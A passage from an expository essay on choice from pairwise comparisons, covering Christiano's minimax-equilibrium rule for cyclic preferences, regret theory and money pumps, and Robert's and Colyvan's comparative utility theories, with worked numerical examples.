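Least squares assumes that each option has a value and that the agent has measured the differences badly. Christiano drops this assumption in *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay about training AI systems from human judgments. He finds it much easier to say which of two actions is better than to rate one on a fixed scale, which he finds hard. He wants a rule that works even if the answers form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

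His rule treats the comparisons as a two-player game. Each player picks an option, and the estimated difference between the two options is one player's gain and the other's loss. The agent chooses by the game's minimax equilibrium, a possibly random way of choosing that no option can beat on average. If one option beats all the others, as X does with estimates of 3, 2 and −4, the agent chooses it. If all three estimates are +1, the game is rock-paper-scissors and the agent chooses each option a third of the time.

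The two methods disagree when a cycle is uneven. Suppose the estimates of X−Y, Y−Z and Z−X are 1, 2 and 3. Least squares subtracts 2 from each, which puts Y and Z level and X 1 below them. In the equilibrium, the agent chooses X with probability 1/3, Y with probability 1/2 and Z with probability 1/6. So it picks X, which least squares ranks last, twice as often as Z.

Christiano thinks the equilibrium is the only solution that could make sense when preferences consist only of comparisons. When an agent is estimating profits or lives saved, each option has a value, and least squares makes better use of that fact.

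### Theories that make comparison basic

Some theories of choice compare options with each other for reasons unrelated to limited computing power. In regret theory, people care about how an option turns out relative to what they gave up. The theory allows regret to grow faster than the difference in payoff, so missing out on $100 can feel more than twice as bad as missing out on $50.

If the three columns in the earlier table of parts are treated as three equally likely states, each option has an expected value of 0.5. X is worse than Y by 0.5 in two states and better by 1 in the other. If regret grows with the cube of the difference, X's average advantage over Y is (−1/8 + 1 − 1/8)/3 = 1/4, so the agent prefers X to Y. By the same calculation, it prefers Y to Z and Z to X.

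This agent has coherent credences, and its expected values are exactly linear, with E[X−Y] and E[X] − E[Y] both 0. The cycle comes from its preferences, so a least-squares repair would erase them instead of correcting an error. *Transitive regret* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2011) shows that regret-based preferences must be intransitive, as in this cycle, unless they agree with expected utility.

Loomes and Sugden's *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* extends the theory to choices among more than two options. It shows that a person with cyclic pairwise preferences need not keep trading forever, and argues that they therefore need not lose everything to a money pump. In a comment on his own post, Demski describes a related theory by John Quiggin, in which the bookie must keep every earlier offer open. This blocks the money pump, though similar arguments still restrict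 what the agent can prefer.

*Expected comparative utility theory* (Robert 2022) scores an option by subtracting the utility of the best alternative from the option's own utility in each state, then averaging over the states. With two options, the scores are E[X] − E[Y] and E[Y] − E[X], so the theory ranks them as expected utility does. With three or more, the rankings can differ even if the agent's credences are coherent.

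Robert argues that an option worth 100 is more worthy of choice when the best alternative is worth −100 than when the best alternative is worth 99. Ranking risky options by this difference has an odd consequence, although the difference seems a reasonable measure of how much the choice matters. Here, a and b are the original options, and c is a third that is worse than a in both states.

| | First state (50%) | Second state (50%) | Expected utility | Score with a and b only | Score with all three |
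|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 | −4 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| c | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | | −5.5 |

Adding c makes b the best option, although nobody would choose c. Robert gives a similar example where one state has a probability of 0.001, and accepts that people could manipulate a choice by inventing alternatives. He proposes ignoring outcomes whose probability is close enough to zero, but that does not help here because both states have a probability of 50%.

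Adding an option can also reverse a least-squares ranking. If an agent estimates X−Y at 1 and then estimates both Y−Z and Z−X at 3, the least-squares repair changes X−Y to −4/3. But the two comparisons with Z together imply that X−Y is −6, so they are evidence about X and Y. In Robert's theory, the agent already knows every utility and probability, so adding c gives it no new information about a or b.

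Robert also describes a theory by Mark Colyvan, *relative expectation theory*, which compares two options by averaging the difference between them in each state. With finitely many states that do not depend on the agent's choice, linearity ensures that it agrees with expected utility. It can also compare options when their separate expected values cannot. Suppose a game tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, and twice as much for each further toss. If utility equals money, the expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. A second game that pays $1 more in every case also has an infinite expected value, and the difference between the two infinities is undefined. But the second game pays $1 more in every state, so the average difference is $1, and Colyvan's agent chooses the second game.
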